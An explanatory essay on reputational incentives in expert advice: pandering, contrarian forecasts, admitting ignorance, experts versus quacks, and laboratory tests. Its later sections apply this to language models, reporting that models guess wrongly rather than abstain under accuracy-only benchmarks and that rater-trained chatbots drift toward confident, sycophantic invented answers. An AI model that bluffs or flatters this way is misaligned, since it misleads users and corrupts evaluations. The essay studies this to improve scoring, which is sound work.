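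If too many bad analysts predicted a loss, doing so would stop being impressive. In the most informative equilibrium that Ottaviani and Sørensen describe, good analysts report honestly, while bad analysts whose research points to a loss sometimes report a loss and sometimes a profit. With these numbers, the latter report a loss about 38% of the time. At that rate, they expect the same reputation from either report. The table shows the resulting reputations, starting from 50%.

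| Report | Before the truth is known | If it proves right | If it proves wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 58% | 83% | 35% |
| Profit | 48% | 53% | 11% |

An analyst's reputation now improves when she predicts a loss, even before anyone knows whether she is right, because good analysts predict losses 26% of the time and bad ones only 19%. A predicted loss also raises the audience's estimate of the chance of a loss from 20% to 49%, and a predicted profit lowers it to 12%. However, some of the dissent is *contrarian reporting*, in which an advisor contradicts the general opinion to look competent. When a bad analyst predicts a loss, she privately thinks a profit is 80% likely.

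Advisors cannot show their competence by simply stating it, because all of them would claim to be excellent. But they can hint at it by being bold, since a forecaster with precise evidence will often reach an estimate far from the general expectation, while one with poor evidence will stay close to it. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that forecasters are therefore tempted to exaggerate if the audience expects them to report their final estimates. If the audience expects them to report their raw evidence, they are tempted to shade it towards the general expectation, though in some of the cases studied the temptation is weaker for more competent forecasters.

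Brett Trueman, in his 1994 work on stock analysts, was the first to consider forecasters who know their own ability, and the equilibrium in the table resembles his. He found that analysts may prefer forecasts close to prior expectations even when their information justifies a more extreme one. In a 1996 model by Canice Prendergast and Lars Stole, the expert is a manager who makes the investment herself, and observers judge her by her decision without seeing whether it was right. She reveals everything she knows, but she exaggerates, investing more or less than her evidence warrants. Gilat Levy found in 2004 that decision-makers who want to look able contradict public opinion and other people's recommendations too often, and that some refuse free advice.

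An audience should give dissent more weight when advisors know how competent they are and incompetent ones seldom dissent. If incompetent analysts predicted losses as often as competent ones, the audience could learn nothing about an analyst's competence from a predicted loss until it saw whether the loss happened.

### A laboratory test

These predictions are hard to test on real forecasters because outsiders rarely know what evidence a forecaster had. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022) avoided this problem in *Looking into Crystal Balls* by running the game in a laboratory with 94 participants, some acting as reporters and the rest as evaluators.

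Each round used a ball with a visible shell and a hidden core, each blue or orange. The core stood for the truth and the shell for the reporter's signal. Half the time the ball came from an informative urn, where shell and core always matched. Otherwise it came from an uninformative urn, where the shell's colour was unrelated to the core's. The reporter did not know which urn the ball came from. She reported a shell colour to an evaluator, who then saw the core and estimated the probability that the urn was informative. Reporters earned more when this estimate was higher, and evaluators earned more when it was accurate.

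The share of blue cores was 60% in some rounds and 80% in others. A reporter with a blue shell had to report blue, so the only possible lie was to call an orange shell blue. When 60% of cores are blue, a core under an orange shell is 67% likely to be orange, and honesty can be an equilibrium. When 80% are blue, a core under an orange shell is still 57% likely to be blue, and the only equilibrium is to report blue every time.

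Participants played 64 rounds with randomly changing partners, and reporters chose in advance whether to report an orange shell honestly. Once reporters had experience of each setting, they chose honesty 49% of the time when 60% of cores were blue and 37% of the time when 80% were. The difference is statistically significant and in the predicted direction, but the theory predicts no honesty in the 80% setting.

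Individual reporters differed widely. In both settings, 41% lied most of the time and 30% were mostly honest. Another 15% mostly told the truth in the 60% setting and mostly lied in the 80% one. This last group and the consistent liars both fit the theory, because always reporting blue is also an equilibrium in the 60% setting. Meloso and colleagues suggest that the consistently honest reporters may have disliked lying. Liars in the 60% setting lost little, because honesty would have raised their expected reputation by only 2.4 percentage points, whereas lying in the 80% setting raised it by 10.4 points.

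Reporters lied more in the 80% setting, so whether a blue report matched the core was weaker evidence about the urn. More surprisingly, evaluators reacted to it more strongly than in the 60% setting, although they should have reacted less. In the 60% setting, they put the chance of an informative urn at 54% on average after a correct blue report and 35% after an incorrect one, a gap of 19 points. In the 80% setting, the figures were 56% and 30%, a gap of 26 points. Given how often reporters were actually honest, Bayes' rule implies gaps of about 17 points in the 60% setting and 11 in the 80% setting.

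Meloso and colleagues show that evaluators would behave this way if they mistook accuracy for honesty, treating correct reports as truthful and incorrect ones as lies. This mistake made lying less profitable than it would have been with better-informed evaluators, but lying was still profitable in the 80% setting.

The experimenters also replaced the evaluators with computers. When 60% of cores were blue and the computer treated every report as honest, reporters learned to be honest. When the computer started with no firm estimate of their honesty and updated it from their behaviour, reporters acted much as they did with human evaluators. Honesty is the better strategy in the 60% setting if the evaluator is trusting, because she takes an incorrect blue report as proof that the urn was uninformative. A suspicious evaluator allows that the reporter may have been hiding an orange shell, so she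 penalises the mistake less, which makes lying safer.

In Bocconi University's *Why pundits can be unreliable*, Ottaviani advises firms to trust experts more when the outcome is more uncertain. The experiment supports this, although the difference in honesty was modest. Nunnari adds that evaluators should reward accuracy after the event rather than the advice itself. That would help where people reward agreeable advice, but it would not be enough for the analyst whose audience thinks a profit 80% likely, because her audience already judges her by accuracy and this is why she panders.

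The experiment tested only pandering. No reporter knew which urn she had, and none could report a blue shell as orange, so contrarian reporting could not appear.

### Why experts give simple advice

An advisor can also protect her reputation by leaving things out. *Why do experts give simple advice?* (Davies, 2022) considers an expert who can offer a simple rule, such as "take this drug", or a complex one, such as "take this drug only if you have this symptom". The drug helps half of patients, so the simple rule is right half the time whoever gives it. A competent expert's complex rule is right more often. An incompetent expert names a symptom unrelated to whether the drug works, so her complex rule is also right half the time.

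The expert wants the patient to make the right choice, but she also wants a good reputation, and she does not know whether she is competent. The patient can learn about her competence from the success or failure of the complex rule, but not from the simple rule.

Suppose that half of experts are competent, and that complex rules are right 90% of the time when they come from competent experts and 50% of the time when they come from the rest. Complex advice is then right 70% of the time, and an expert who gives it sees her reputation rise from 50% to 64% if it works and fall to 17% if it fails. Her average reputation is still 50%, so an expert who cared about her reputation only on average would give the complex rule because it helps patients more. She has a reason to avoid it only if a fall in reputation hurts her more than an equal rise helps.

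For instance, she may lose her job if her reputation drops below 50%. The simple rule keeps the job safe. The complex rule carries a 30% chance of losing it but makes the patient 20 percentage points more likely to choose correctly. She gives the complex rule only if she values keeping her job at most two-thirds as much as the patient's choosing correctly. An employer could get the better advice by promising to keep her even if she is wrong, or by making clear that it will not rehire her whatever happens. Under either policy, a mistake does not affect whether she keeps the job.

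The model assumes that patients do not know which symptoms matter unless the expert mentions them, so they cannot blame her for leaving one out. It also assumes that they can check how informative a symptom would be if she is competent. Davies compares this to the early months of COVID-19, when the science was new, but calls the assumption intentionally unrealistic. Experts may also simplify because complicated advice is hard to follow, but in the model they could have a reason to simplify even if their audience could follow it effortlessly.

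Davies shows that when experts know whether they are competent and their jobs are at stake, incompetent experts copy whatever competent ones do. If only incompetent experts gave simple rules, a simple rule would reveal their incompetence. Because both types choose the same rule, the choice reveals nothing about competence, and the audience can learn about it only from whether complex advice works. In the analysts' case, by contrast, a predicted loss was itself some evidence of competence.

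An expert who knows she is competent is bolder, because she expects her complex rule to work 90% of the time instead of 70%. With the same numbers, she gives the complex rule as long as she values her job less than four times as much as a correct choice by the patient. Above that level, Davies finds no equilibrium.

A good reputation may make an advisor more cautious. Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, model an expert who recommends either a safe option or a risky one. The audience finds out whether she was right only if it tries the risky option. If success would improve her reputation by *G* and failure would damage it by *L*, she recommends the risky option only when she thinks its chance of success is at least

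$$\frac{L}{G+L}$$

Suppose that risky recommendations succeed 90% of the time when the expert is competent and 50% of the time when she is not. An expert with a reputation of 50% would gain 14 points from a success and lose 33 from a failure, so she needs to be 70% confident of success to recommend the risky option. An expert with a reputation of 90% would gain only 4 points and lose 26, so she needs to be 86% confident. A bonus for success worth as much to her as 20 points of reputation would lower that 86% to about 52%.

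The result requires that, as an expert's reputation rises, the harm from failure grows relative to the benefit from success. Lukyanov and Vlasova give counterexamples in which the pattern reverses. Where the result holds, highly regarded experts recommend risky options less often but succeed more often when they do. When they recommend the safe option, it is therefore weaker evidence against the risky one. For example, a celebrated surgeon may recommend the conventional operation despite thinking that the new one has an 80% chance of success.

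## Why advisors answer when they do not know

The experts in those models always have some advice to give. In practice, people also ask advisors questions the advisors cannot answer, and the advisors often answer anyway. When Daryl Morey, later a basketball executive, interviewed at the consulting firm McKinsey, the interviewers told him he was not certain enough of his opinions. He said this was because he wasn't certain. They replied that clients were paying half a million dollars a year, so he had to be sure. Backus and Little (2018) quote this story in a preprint of *I Don't Know*. In the published version, Backus and Little (2020) work out when an expert who cares about her reputation will admit ignorance.

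### Checking the answer and checking the question

In their main example, the head of an environmental agency must decide how strictly to regulate a chemical, and asks an expert whether it is harmful. The expert is either competent or incompetent, and knows which. The question is answerable if the research literature settles it. A competent expert finds the answer if there is one, and otherwise learns that nobody knows. An incompetent expert learns nothing, not even whether the question is answerable.

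Suppose that half of experts are competent, 30% of questions are answerable, and only competent experts can answer them. An expert then knows the answer only 15% of the time, and 41% of the experts who don't know are competent. An honest "I don't know" therefore lowers the estimated chance that an expert is competent from 50% to 41%, even if she is competent and the question is unanswerable.

If the agency never learns anything more, an expert who cares only about her reputation has no reason to accept that loss. If every uninformed expert guesses, answers are right only 57.5% of the time, and the agency cannot tell which experts know the answer.

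Backus and Little show that checking whether answers turn out to be right is not enough to make experts honest. Suppose the agency expects experts to be honest, so that a correct answer raises an expert's reputation to 100%. An expert who guesses will be right half the time. If she is wrong, the agency should conclude only that she did not know the answer, because a competent expert facing an unanswerable question wouldn't know it either and would be just as likely to guess wrong. Her reputation is then 41%, the same as if she had admitted her ignorance. She therefore does better by guessing, which gives her an average reputation of 71%.

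This argument depends on what the agency may conclude from a wrong answer. Bayes' rule alone does not determine that, because if everyone were honest there would be no wrong answers. An agency could threaten to treat every mistake as proof of incompetence. If 90% of experts were competent, the threat would work, because an expert who admitted ignorance would keep a reputation of 86%, while one who guessed would average only 50%. Backus and Little reject such threats as not credible, since competent and incompetent experts who lack the answer have the same reasons to guess. But an agency that could commit in advance to dismissing anyone who is wrong might get more honesty than their result suggests.

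The agency does better if it later learns whether the question was answerable. A competent expert is no better than an incompetent one at guessing the answer to an unanswerable question, but she knows that it is unanswerable. If the agency expects honesty, reputations in the example are as follows.

| | Question was answerable | Question was unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Expert gives an answer | 100% | 0% |
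| Expert says "I don't know" | 0% | 50% |

A competent expert who finds that the literature is silent can safely say so, because she knows that the check will support her. An incompetent expert has to gamble. If she says "I don't know", she has a 70% chance of keeping a reputation of 50%, for an average of 35%. If she guesses, she has a 30% chance of a reputation of 100%, for an average of 30%. She therefore admits her ignorance too. In general, if *g* is the share of experts who are competent and *e* the share of questions that are answerable, everyone can be honest when (1 − *e*)*g* is at least *e*, or equivalently

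$$e \le \frac{g}{1+g}$$

The experts must also care slightly about the agency's decision, or the agency must check the answer as well. Otherwise an expert who knows the chemical is harmful would have no reason to say "harmful" instead of "harmless".

If half of experts are competent, full honesty is possible only when at most a third of questions are answerable. When half of questions are answerable, incompetent experts guess half the time, and a quarter of all the answers are wrong. The agency's decisions are then slightly worse on average than when a third of questions are answerable, even though more experts know the answer. When 80% of questions are answerable, incompetent experts always guess, so only competent experts say "I don't know". Admitting ignorance on routine questions can therefore be a sign of competence.

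The remedy requires someone who can tell whether a question was answerable, and the audience often cannot. Backus and Little suggest peer review, consulting several experts, or having someone trained in research methods do the evaluation. In the preprint, they argue that firms with hard questions may do best to have experts manage other experts, as in the research labs of technology companies.

### What the timing of a prediction reveals

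An advisor who does not know the answer today may know it next week. In *Timing of Predictions in Dynamic Cheap Talk*, Smirnov and Starkov (2026) consider an analyst who can make one prediction about a coming event, whenever she chooses, or stay silent. An expert may learn the outcome before it becomes public, but a quack never does. The analyst knows which she is and cares about her reputation both before and after the event.

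They look for an equilibrium in which experts report what they know as soon as they know it and never guess. A wrong prediction then proves that the analyst is a quack, unlike in Backus and Little's model, where competent experts also guess. At every date, there must be some chance that a quack makes a prediction. If only experts predicted at some date, a quack could gain a perfect reputation by predicting then too.

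An expert who already knows the outcome could wait before announcing it. She will speak at once only if an early correct prediction earns her enough extra reputation. Quacks also want that reward, but they have only an even chance of being right. For them to be equally willing to predict early or late, predicting early must have another disadvantage, which is that an analyst who stays silent looks better in the meantime.

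For example, suppose that half of analysts are experts, both outcomes are equally likely, and there are two periods before the event. An expert has a 50% chance of learning the outcome in the first period and, failing that, a 50% chance in the second. An analyst's earnings are proportional to the square of the odds that she is an expert. In equilibrium, 52% of quacks predict in the first period, and 59% of the remaining quacks in the second. Reputations start at 50% and change as follows.

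| Prediction made in | Before the outcome is known | If right | If wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First period | 49% | 66% | 0% |
| Second period | 47% | 64% | 0% |

If an analyst says nothing, her reputation rises to 51% after the first period and 56% by the end, because quacks speak more often than experts do. Early predictions are also more reliable than late ones, though only slightly here, with 74.4% correct against 73.7%.

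Quacks make predictions only because the highest reputations bring disproportionately large rewards, as they may for star fund managers. Smirnov and Starkov find that without these disproportionate rewards, analysts would all make their predictions on a single date.

Their result fits several studies in which earlier forecasts of company earnings were more informative. The usual explanation is that later analysts copy earlier ones. Smirnov and Starkov show that the pattern could arise without any copying, but the studies do not establish which explanation is right. Someone judging a lone forecaster therefore has some reason to give an early correct forecast more credit, but only where experts gain their information gradually and report it promptly. If good analysts took longer because they did more research, late forecasts could be better.

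### How a possible quack changes what informed advisors say

A quack's guesses make informed advisors' reports less credible. The possibility that an advisor is uninformed can also change what informed advisors say, an effect that Srivastava, Mylovanov and Vohra (2024) study in *Bayesian Bullshit*. The title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for speech that is indifferent to the truth and considered it a greater enemy of truth than lying. Unlike Backus and Little, Srivastava et al. assume that informed advisors have a conflict of interest, as in Crawford and Sobel's model.

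Suppose a homeowner must decide how much to spend on her roof. The right amount is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $10,000. A roofer who has inspected the roof knows the right amount but wants her to spend $2,000 more. He can tell her it is a "small job" or a "big job".

If she knows that he has inspected the roof, he says "small job" only when the right amount is below $1,000. At exactly $1,000, he would like her to spend $3,000. She would spend $500 after hearing "small job" and $5,500 after hearing "big job", and he finds these equally bad because both are $2,500 away from what he wants. She therefore rarely hears "small job" and learns little when she hears "big job".

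Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the advisor has never looked at the roof and wants her to spend as little as possible. Such an advisor always says "small job". The homeowner allows for this and spends about $2,400 when she hears it. An informed roofer now has less to lose by saying "small job", so he says it whenever the right amount is below about $2,300. The two messages divide the possibilities more evenly, and her typical error (the root mean square) falls from about $2,470 to $2,320, even though one advisor in ten knows nothing about the roof.

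If the uninformed roofer instead wants her to spend as much as possible, he always says "big job". She then spends slightly less when she hears it, so informed roofers say it even more often. Her typical error rises to about $2,530, which is closer to what Frankfurt feared.

The benefit in the first case depends on the roofer's bias. If he wanted her to overspend by only $1,000, the same 10% chance of an uninformed advisor who prefers low spending would make her decisions worse. It would also make an honest roofer with no bias less informative. Srivastava and colleagues therefore show that bullshit does not always do more harm than lying, but in their model uninformed advisors do not help where the informed ones are already honest.

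### Why language models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods *hallucinations*.

Some of the false answers that language models give come from their initial training rather than from incentives. In that training, a model learns to reproduce the patterns of a large body of text. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays do not. Kalai and colleagues show that even if the text contained no errors, a model that matched the text's statistics well would still produce falsehoods about such facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appeared only once, they would expect the model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong.

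Developers then train the model further, partly to reduce such errors. But they also compare models by their scores on standard tests, and most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, grades how useful replies are to real users, and under its instructions "I don't know" could score lower than a reply containing factual errors.

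They propose subtracting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. The test-maker chooses a confidence threshold *t*. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model has a probability *c* of being right, its expected score from answering is

$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{c-t}{1-t}$$

The expected score from answering is positive only when *c*, the probability of being right, is greater than the threshold *t*. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. At 75%, a model that is 80% likely to be right gains 0.2 points on average by answering, while one that is 60% likely to be right loses 0.6.

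American college admission tests once penalised wrong answers. Stating the penalty matters because how confident a model should be before it answers depends on how the answer will be used. A wrong guess about an acronym does little harm, but a wrong guess about how many people a lift can carry may do a lot. If the question does not state the penalty, a model that answers only when confident and one that guesses more readily are each right for some uses, and the score partly reflects which model's threshold happens to match the test-maker's.

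### How often models guessed in 2026

In February 2026, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tested four leading models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, for their paper *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Many of the questions are obscure, such as one about the years in which Santa Anna was vice-president of Mexico. When the question did not mention scoring, the models performed as follows.

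| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% |

The last two columns are calculated from the scores Kalai and colleagues published with and without a one-point penalty, so rounding may put them off by about a point. Three of the models almost always answered. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest accuracy, but it declined to answer about half of the questions it did not get right. The experiment was not a controlled comparison of the four, and error rates on everyday questions are probably lower. The website Live in the Future reports that on a different knowledge test, GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, got 57% of questions right but gave a wrong answer nearly nine times in ten when it lacked the knowledge. This report is second-hand, so it deserves less weight.

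Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple remedy, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. This cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from 28% to about 9%, but its right answers also fell, from 71% to 61%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would therefore reject the remedy, even though it raises the score from 43 to 52 when each mistake loses a point. The other three models also became less accurate but scored higher with the penalty. When the question stated the scoring rule, the remedy improved every model's score at every penalty, using an adapted version for tests with no penalty.

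Accuracy can be a misleading way to compare models. On the same questions, two smaller OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, were right 20.6% and 16.0% of the time. But o4-mini was wrong 76.8% of the time and GPT-5-mini only 20.8%, because GPT-5-mini usually declined to answer. When told that only correct answers would count, GPT-5-mini answered almost every question. Its right answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its wrong answers by 55.9. It gained only about one correct answer for every eleven extra questions it answered, which suggests that it had mostly been right to abstain.

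However, stating a penalty does not ensure that a model will accurately estimate its chance of being right. The four larger models abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, but without the remedy they all scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, worse than if they had answered nothing.

### How far the comparison with experts goes

A language model under ordinary test scoring has the same incentive to guess as the expert whose answers the agency checks. In Backus and Little's model, an expert who guesses wrong ends up with the same reputation as one who says "I don't know". Most tests likewise give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". In both cases, guessing can bring a gain, and a wrong guess is no worse than admitting ignorance.

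Human judgements of competence can also affect a model's training directly. In one common method, people compare answers, and developers use their choices to train a *reward model*, which scores the language model's output. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones and that reward models learn this preference. The language model is then rewarded for sounding competent, much as a consultant is.

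But a language model may not care about its reputation, or about anything else. An expert may become more careful if she expects to lose clients over a mistake, whereas users' loss of trust in a chatbot does not change its next answer unless the developer retrains or replaces it. The developer may care about reputation instead, since it wants high scores and may fear that users will dislike uncertain answers. Kalai and colleagues' experiment shows that accuracy scores would discourage a developer from adopting a useful remedy, but it does not show that developers always follow those scores. For example, OpenAI, where some of the research team worked, released GPT-5-mini although it scored below o4-mini on this test.

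The difference also makes the problem easier to solve in one respect, because a developer can choose how many points to deduct for a wrong answer, whether 3 or 9. The environmental agency can punish a wrong answer only by lowering its opinion of the expert, and it cannot reasonably lower it further than the evidence warrants. Checking answers can therefore be enough for a developer to reward a model for abstaining, without establishing whether each question was answerable. Unanswerable questions still matter, since OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out that no improvement in accuracy will remove them.

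The problem is harder with language models in another respect, because a model's estimate of its own chances may be wrong, as the negative scores suggest. Backus and Little's experts always know whether they have found the answer, so the only difficulty is getting them to admit when they have not. If a model is 90% confident of answers that are right only 60% of the time, it will answer when the threshold is 75% and lose an average of 0.6 points per answer.

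## Choosing between an informed and an uninformed advisor

Most advisors in the models so far speak alone, but Joe Riley and Goldman's novice had to choose between two. Hörner and Onuchic study an extreme version of this choice, between an expert who knows the truth and a quack who knows nothing. A judge with some rough knowledge of her own hears both and must pick one. She wants to pick the expert, while each speaker only wants to be picked.

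An advisor who speaks alone and wants a good reputation usually panders. Hörner and Onuchic find that competition with an uninformed advisor can make an informed one fully honest, provided that the judge chooses between them in the right way when she cannot tell them apart.

### Why a coin toss encourages pandering

Suppose a woman wants to know when her house was built, and every year between 1800 and 1900 is equally likely. Two historians each give her a date, and she will hire one of them to write the history of the house. One has read the deeds and the other is guessing. Her own estimate, based on the brickwork, may be wrong by up to 25 years either way, and every error in that range is equally likely. She can rule out any date more than 25 years from her estimate, but she has no reason to prefer one of the remaining dates to another.

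If the expert tells the truth, his answer is always plausible to her. So when only one answer is plausible, she knows who the expert is. When both are plausible and the quack picks years at random, each answer is equally likely to be the true one, and she can do no better than guess.

But a quack who expects a coin toss will answer 1850, the middle of the range, rather than pick a year at random. He has a half chance of winning if his answer is plausible and none otherwise, so he chooses the year she is least likely to rule out.

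| Quack's answer | Chance that it is plausible | Chance of winning with a coin toss | How often she must pick it, when plausible, to remove his preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1850 | 50% | 25% | 42% |
| 1825 or 1875 | 44% | 22% | 48% |
| 1800 or 1900 | 25% | 13% | 83% |

If the quack pandered to her by always saying 1850, she would have good reason to distrust that answer, since few houses date from exactly 1850. An expert who found 1850 in the deeds would then do better to lie and say 1852, which she would find plausible 96% of the time.

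Hörner and Onuchic's remedy is for the judge to favour the more extreme of two plausible answers, meaning the one further from the middle of the range. She is less likely to find such answers plausible. In one version of the rule, the chance that she picks the more extreme answer rises from 50% when that answer is close to 1850 to 83% when it is 1800 or 1900. The quack then wins 21% of the time whichever year he names, so he is willing to name years at random.

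The expert cannot gain by exaggerating. If the quack says 1875 instead of 1850, the risk that the judge will find his answer implausible rises from 50% to 56%, and her favour makes up for that. If an expert who knows that the house dates from 1850 says 1875, the risk rises from zero to 50%, which is far more than her favour can make up for. An expert who tells the truth wins 71% of the time if the house dates from 1850 and 96% of the time if it dates from 1900.

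The judge can favour extreme answers without picking the expert less often, because she does so only when each speaker is equally likely to be the expert and any way of choosing would be right half the time. Hörner and Onuchic's result differs from Ottaviani and Sørensen's because she has this freedom. If the historians cared directly about how competent she thought they were, two equally plausible answers would have to earn them equal rewards, and the quack would pander again. Whether competition keeps experts honest may therefore depend on whether they want to be thought competent or to be hired.

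The advice is consistent with Dworczak and Smolin's cap on extreme reports, because the cap is meant for a hostile advisor. Hörner and Onuchic's quack only wants the judge to choose him, and she has already rejected any answer that conflicts with her own evidence.

### How often the judge is wrong, and who learns most

Let *e* be the largest possible error in the judge's own estimate, divided by half the range of possible answers. For the house it is 25/50, or 0.5. She goes wrong only when both answers are plausible, and then half the time, so her error rate is

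$$\frac{1}{2}\left(e - \frac{e^2}{3}\right)$$

This is 21% when *e* is 0.5 and 33% when *e* is 1. Hörner and Onuchic prove that no other equilibrium lets her pick the expert more often. A longer debate would not help her do so, nor would committing to a selection rule in advance. She makes more mistakes when the second speaker hears the first than when both speak at once, if *e* is below a quarter and the expert tells the truth.

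Better-informed judges also learn the truth for certain more often, with probability 1 − *e* + *e*²/3. The table compares three owners of the same house. Variance is the average squared error of an owner's best guess, in squared years.

| Largest error in her own estimate | Picks the quack | Learns the date for certain | Variance before the historians speak | Variance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
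| 5 years | 5% | 90% | 8 | 0.4 |
| 25 years | 21% | 58% | 156 | 36 |
| 50 years | 33% | 33% | 417 | 167 |

Before hearing the historians, none of the three owners knows the exact date. Afterwards, the best-informed owner almost always knows it, while the worst-informed knows it a third of the time. Hörner and Onuchic conclude that hearing the same sources can widen the gap between people who start out knowing different amounts.

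The ranking reverses if learning is measured by the fall in variance, which is 250 for the worst-informed owner, 120 for the middle one and less than 8 for the best-informed. But the worst-informed owner also had the most to learn. As a share of each owner's initial variance, the fall is 60% for her and 95% for the best-informed owner, so by that measure knowledge again helps people learn more.

The judge is more likely to become certain of the truth when it is unusual. With a margin of 25 years, she learns the date for certain half the time if the house dates from 1850 and three-quarters of the time if it dates from 1900, because she can rule out the quack's answer more often in the second case. Less-informed judges become certain less often, but a larger share of the truths they become certain of are unusual.

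Hörner and Onuchic apply this to news, where readers with different background knowledge may see the same reliable and unreliable reports. They cite a survey by Charles Angelucci and Andrea Prat, published in 2024, that asked people to pick out true news stories from fake ones about the same major political events. Whether a story suited someone's politics affected their choice, but differences in socioeconomic background affected it up to ten times as much. This fits the theory if socioeconomic background is a proxy for knowledge, which is plausible, but the survey did not establish it.

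### Human raters and two chatbots

The main application is training chatbots on human raters' choices between two answers. Hörner and Onuchic's expert represents a *grounded* system, which has the document, data or tool that the question requires. The quack represents an ungrounded system, which lacks this but can still write a plausible answer. The rater knows enough to reject some wrong answers but does not know the right one.

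In the best equilibrium, the grounded system always gives the true answer, so every invented answer comes from the ungrounded one. The ungrounded system gives each answer as often as that answer is correct across all questions. Its invented answers are therefore no safer overall than the true ones, and a developer could not detect invention by looking for a surplus of bland replies.

In some variants of the model, the invented answers become more *sycophantic*, meaning closer to what users are already inclined to believe. In one variant, true answers cluster tightly around the middle, and the ungrounded system stops giving the most extreme answers because they are so rarely correct.

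In another case, one system starts with a better reputation. Suppose the owner of the house thinks the first historian is twice as likely as the second to be the expert. If the first historian is the quack, he names only years between 1825 and 1875, whereas the second, if he is the quack, uses the whole range from 1800 to 1900. Her error rate falls from 21% to 16%, because she now has some idea of who the expert is. By the same reasoning, a well-known chatbot that lacks the relevant document should invent more cautious answers than an obscure one. Hörner and Onuchic suggest testing this by changing the subject of the questions, or what users know about a system's identity and reputation, and seeing how its errors change.

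Another variant has no sharp line between plausible and implausible answers. Large errors in the rater's own estimate are rare but always possible, so she can never rule out an answer completely. The ungrounded system still gives every possible answer some of the time, but it gives moderate ones more often than a truthful expert would. The rater tends to pick the more extreme answer, although she picks the more moderate one when her own estimate is near the middle. This variant is probably closer to how people judge chatbots, and it predicts some sycophancy even when raters choose as well as they can.

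### What the result depends on

The model has exactly one expert, but in training both answers may come from the same system, in which case either both are grounded or neither is. If neither is, the rater rewards an invented answer whichever she chooses. Hörner and Onuchic say their theory mainly concerns sources with different levels of expertise, such as two systems with access to different data or tools.

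The result still holds if the expert is imperfectly informed and the quack knows something, but only if the quack's information is a degraded copy of the expert's. For example, the expert system might have a full report and the quack a garbled summary of it. If the two systems search separate databases, each may have evidence that the other lacks, and the proof of truth-telling no longer applies.

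Since there is exactly one expert, each speaker also knows whether the other is the expert. Two rival historians might well know this about each other, but a chatbot usually cannot tell whether its competitor has the right document. The judge must also choose one of the speakers. If she could reject both and commit to a rule in advance, she could use their shared knowledge to identify the expert every time. The 21% error rate therefore results partly from forcing her to choose. Allowing raters to reject both answers might help in practice, but it would not work perfectly with systems that know nothing about each other.

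The most doubtful step is the choice of equilibrium. The game has many, and Hörner and Onuchic select the one that is best for the judge. In the worst, both speakers ignore the truth and she picks between them at random. In another, the expert says only whether the house was built before or after 1850, and the quack gives one of those two answers at random. If only one of them agrees with her own estimate, she picks that speaker. With her 25-year margin, she would pick the quack 31% of the time in this equilibrium, compared with 21% in the one they select.

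Chatbot training does not guarantee the best outcome, which requires the judge to favour extreme answers by exactly the right amount. She does so only when she has no reason to prefer either speaker. A rater could settle such cases by choosing the answer she found more congenial without making more mistakes at that moment, but systems trained on her choices would learn to give congenial answers.

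### An experiment with an expert and a charlatan

Hörner and Onuchic's judge also knows how quacks behave and allows for it. *The Expert and the Charlatan*, by Alysandratos, Boukouras and colleagues, tests whether people make the same allowance when a charlatan tells them what most people already believe.

The experiment used eleven multiple-choice questions about economic policy. To establish the right answers, the researchers surveyed academic economists and kept questions on which at least 70% agreed, although agreement on one later fell to 66% when more economists replied. The computerised "Charlatan" always gave the most popular answer from a survey of 73 members of the Greek public, which was right on six of the eleven questions. The computerised "Expert" gave the economists' answer 85% of the time, or 70% in some sessions, and otherwise answered at random.

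The 272 participants were students at two British universities. They first answered each question themselves, then saw both advisers' answers. Afterwards, they chose one adviser to answer all the questions for them. They knew the two advisers' accuracy rates, but not which adviser had which rate. In most sessions, participants earned more money if they chose the more accurate adviser, but one group of 70 was not paid for correct answers.

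Of the 69 participants who knew only the advisers' accuracy, 15% chose the Expert. The researchers told the other 203 exactly how the Charlatan picked its answers, and 28% of them chose the Expert. Both rates are well below the 50% expected if participants had chosen at random.

The extra information should have reversed most people's choices. Someone who answers 47% of the questions correctly, the average in the first group, can expect to agree with the Expert on about 43%. But the Charlatan's answers came from people much like the participants, and on average 63% of the Greek respondents had given the popular answer. So the adviser who agrees with such a participant more often is probably the Charlatan, and the participant should pick the other one.

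This reasoning applied to anyone who thought they had got six or fewer questions right. Among the fully informed participants, 99 thought they had scored this low and agreed more with the Charlatan, yet only 23 of them chose the Expert. Participants who chose the Charlatan were also slightly more confident in their choice of adviser (66% on average) than those who chose the Expert (60%).

The researchers then revealed the correct answers one by one and let participants switch advisers after each. By the last question, 46% of the first group and 52% of the fully informed group were using the Expert. Alysandratos and colleagues calculate that 70% to 75% would have done so if they had followed Bayes' rule. The figure is below 100% because the Expert's answers were partly random, and in some sessions the Charlatan happened to do as well or better.

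Participants seem to have kept a rough score for each adviser but given extra credit to the one they had chosen first. A model of this kind predicted 84% of their choices, compared with 51% to 56% for the two Bayesian models, although a separate setting for each person gave it an advantage. About half of the participants switched fairly quickly, and a few stayed with their first choice whatever happened. Outside a laboratory, people seldom learn the correct answers to economic policy questions as quickly as these participants did.

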